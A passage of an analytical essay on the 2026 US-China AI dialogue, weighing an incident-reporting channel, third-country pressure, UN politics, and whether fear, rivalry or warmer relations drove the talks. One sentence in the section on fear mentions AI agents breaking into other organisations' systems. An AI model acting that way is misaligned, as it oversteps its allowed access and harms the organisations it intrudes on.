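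Unlike the Helsinki meetings, the AI dialogue has no duty to review compliance and exists only to "exchange views". A short agenda item on whether each side had reported its incidents would bring it closer to Helsinki. Officials will have an opportunity to add one, because the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit mainly for its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

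Disapproval from third countries could deter a rival from breaking a promise when the other rival's disapproval would not. Using the earlier illustration, suppose that China would lose 4 by keeping a promise, that a breach has a 0.8 chance of exposure, and that American disapproval would mean a loss of only 2. The expected loss from breaking the promise is then 1.6, so China breaks it. If disapproval from developing countries would add a loss of 8, the expected loss rises to 8, and China has a reason to comply. But those countries also have to judge whether an excuse is fair. If they accept any complaint about American chip controls as a release from the promise, China's expected loss from breaking it falls below 4, and China will still break it.

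China has given this audience some standing. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times (2026), and Xi's claim to lead on AI governance depends partly on their support. Most of them probably joined for technology and training, though, and a country that relies on Chinese models is not well placed to criticise China for unsafe ones. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky that other countries might copy the notification mechanism. If they did, they would develop their own idea of what counts as an incident, making it harder for either power to claim that a serious one fell outside the definition.

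China is under more pressure at the UN than the United States because it has asked for AI rules to be made there, so refusing to discuss them would look inconsistent. In September 2026, Vice President Han Zheng told the General Assembly that countries should develop AI "for good", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council on AI's risks. But Beijing can point to Trump's opposition to global AI rules when asked why its own proposals have produced no results. His opposition also means that critics of the United States at the UN can quote only the promises of earlier administrations.

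### Fear, rivalry or better relations

Many observers would explain the 2026 talks by shared fear of AI. The timing fits, since the presidents agreed to a dialogue about a month after Anthropic revealed Mythos, and to an incident channel after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes public alarm growing before the September summit. It notes that OpenAI had asked governments that week to set up secure channels for sharing security threats, though Bessent had already proposed a notification mechanism. The subject of the agreement also fits, because a reporting channel is an obvious response to incidents and Biden and Xi's earlier statements had not called for one.

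Fear is only a partial explanation. It was not necessary for talks, since officials met in Geneva in 2024, before any of these incidents. Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry also played down the danger in September 2026. They may have been more worried than they admitted, or may have wanted to calm a worried public without giving up much. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Consistent with this, they agreed on a way to warn each other of accidents but set no limit on building the systems that might cause them.

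Officials and commentators have also explained the talks by relative power. Guancha reports Bessent's claim that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared falling behind. Both claims are boasts, and neither is good evidence of the other side's motives. But neither Bessent nor the commentators suggested that the other government had entered the talks because of something it had promised.

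A general improvement in relations probably mattered as well. The September summit also produced a new Board of Trade and a deal to lower tariffs, and the AI dialogue was one of many items, as it had been at Woodside. Both times, the two governments talked about AI when they were already trying to get along. Between those periods, the talks lapsed despite their promises.

The September texts describe the dialogue as newly established and don't mention Geneva or Lima. They probably would have mentioned one of them if earlier promises had driven the negotiations. This is weak evidence on its own, because Trump had an obvious reason not to credit Biden, but it is consistent with the timing.

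The earlier statements may have had more influence on wording. Bessent described the two countries' common ground as human judgment in command of the technology, and his description of the agreement on military AI repeated part of what Biden and Xi had said in Lima. Human control is one of the few ideas about AI that both governments have repeatedly endorsed, so it is easy for them to agree on. It is also vague enough that neither has yet had to change anything because of it.
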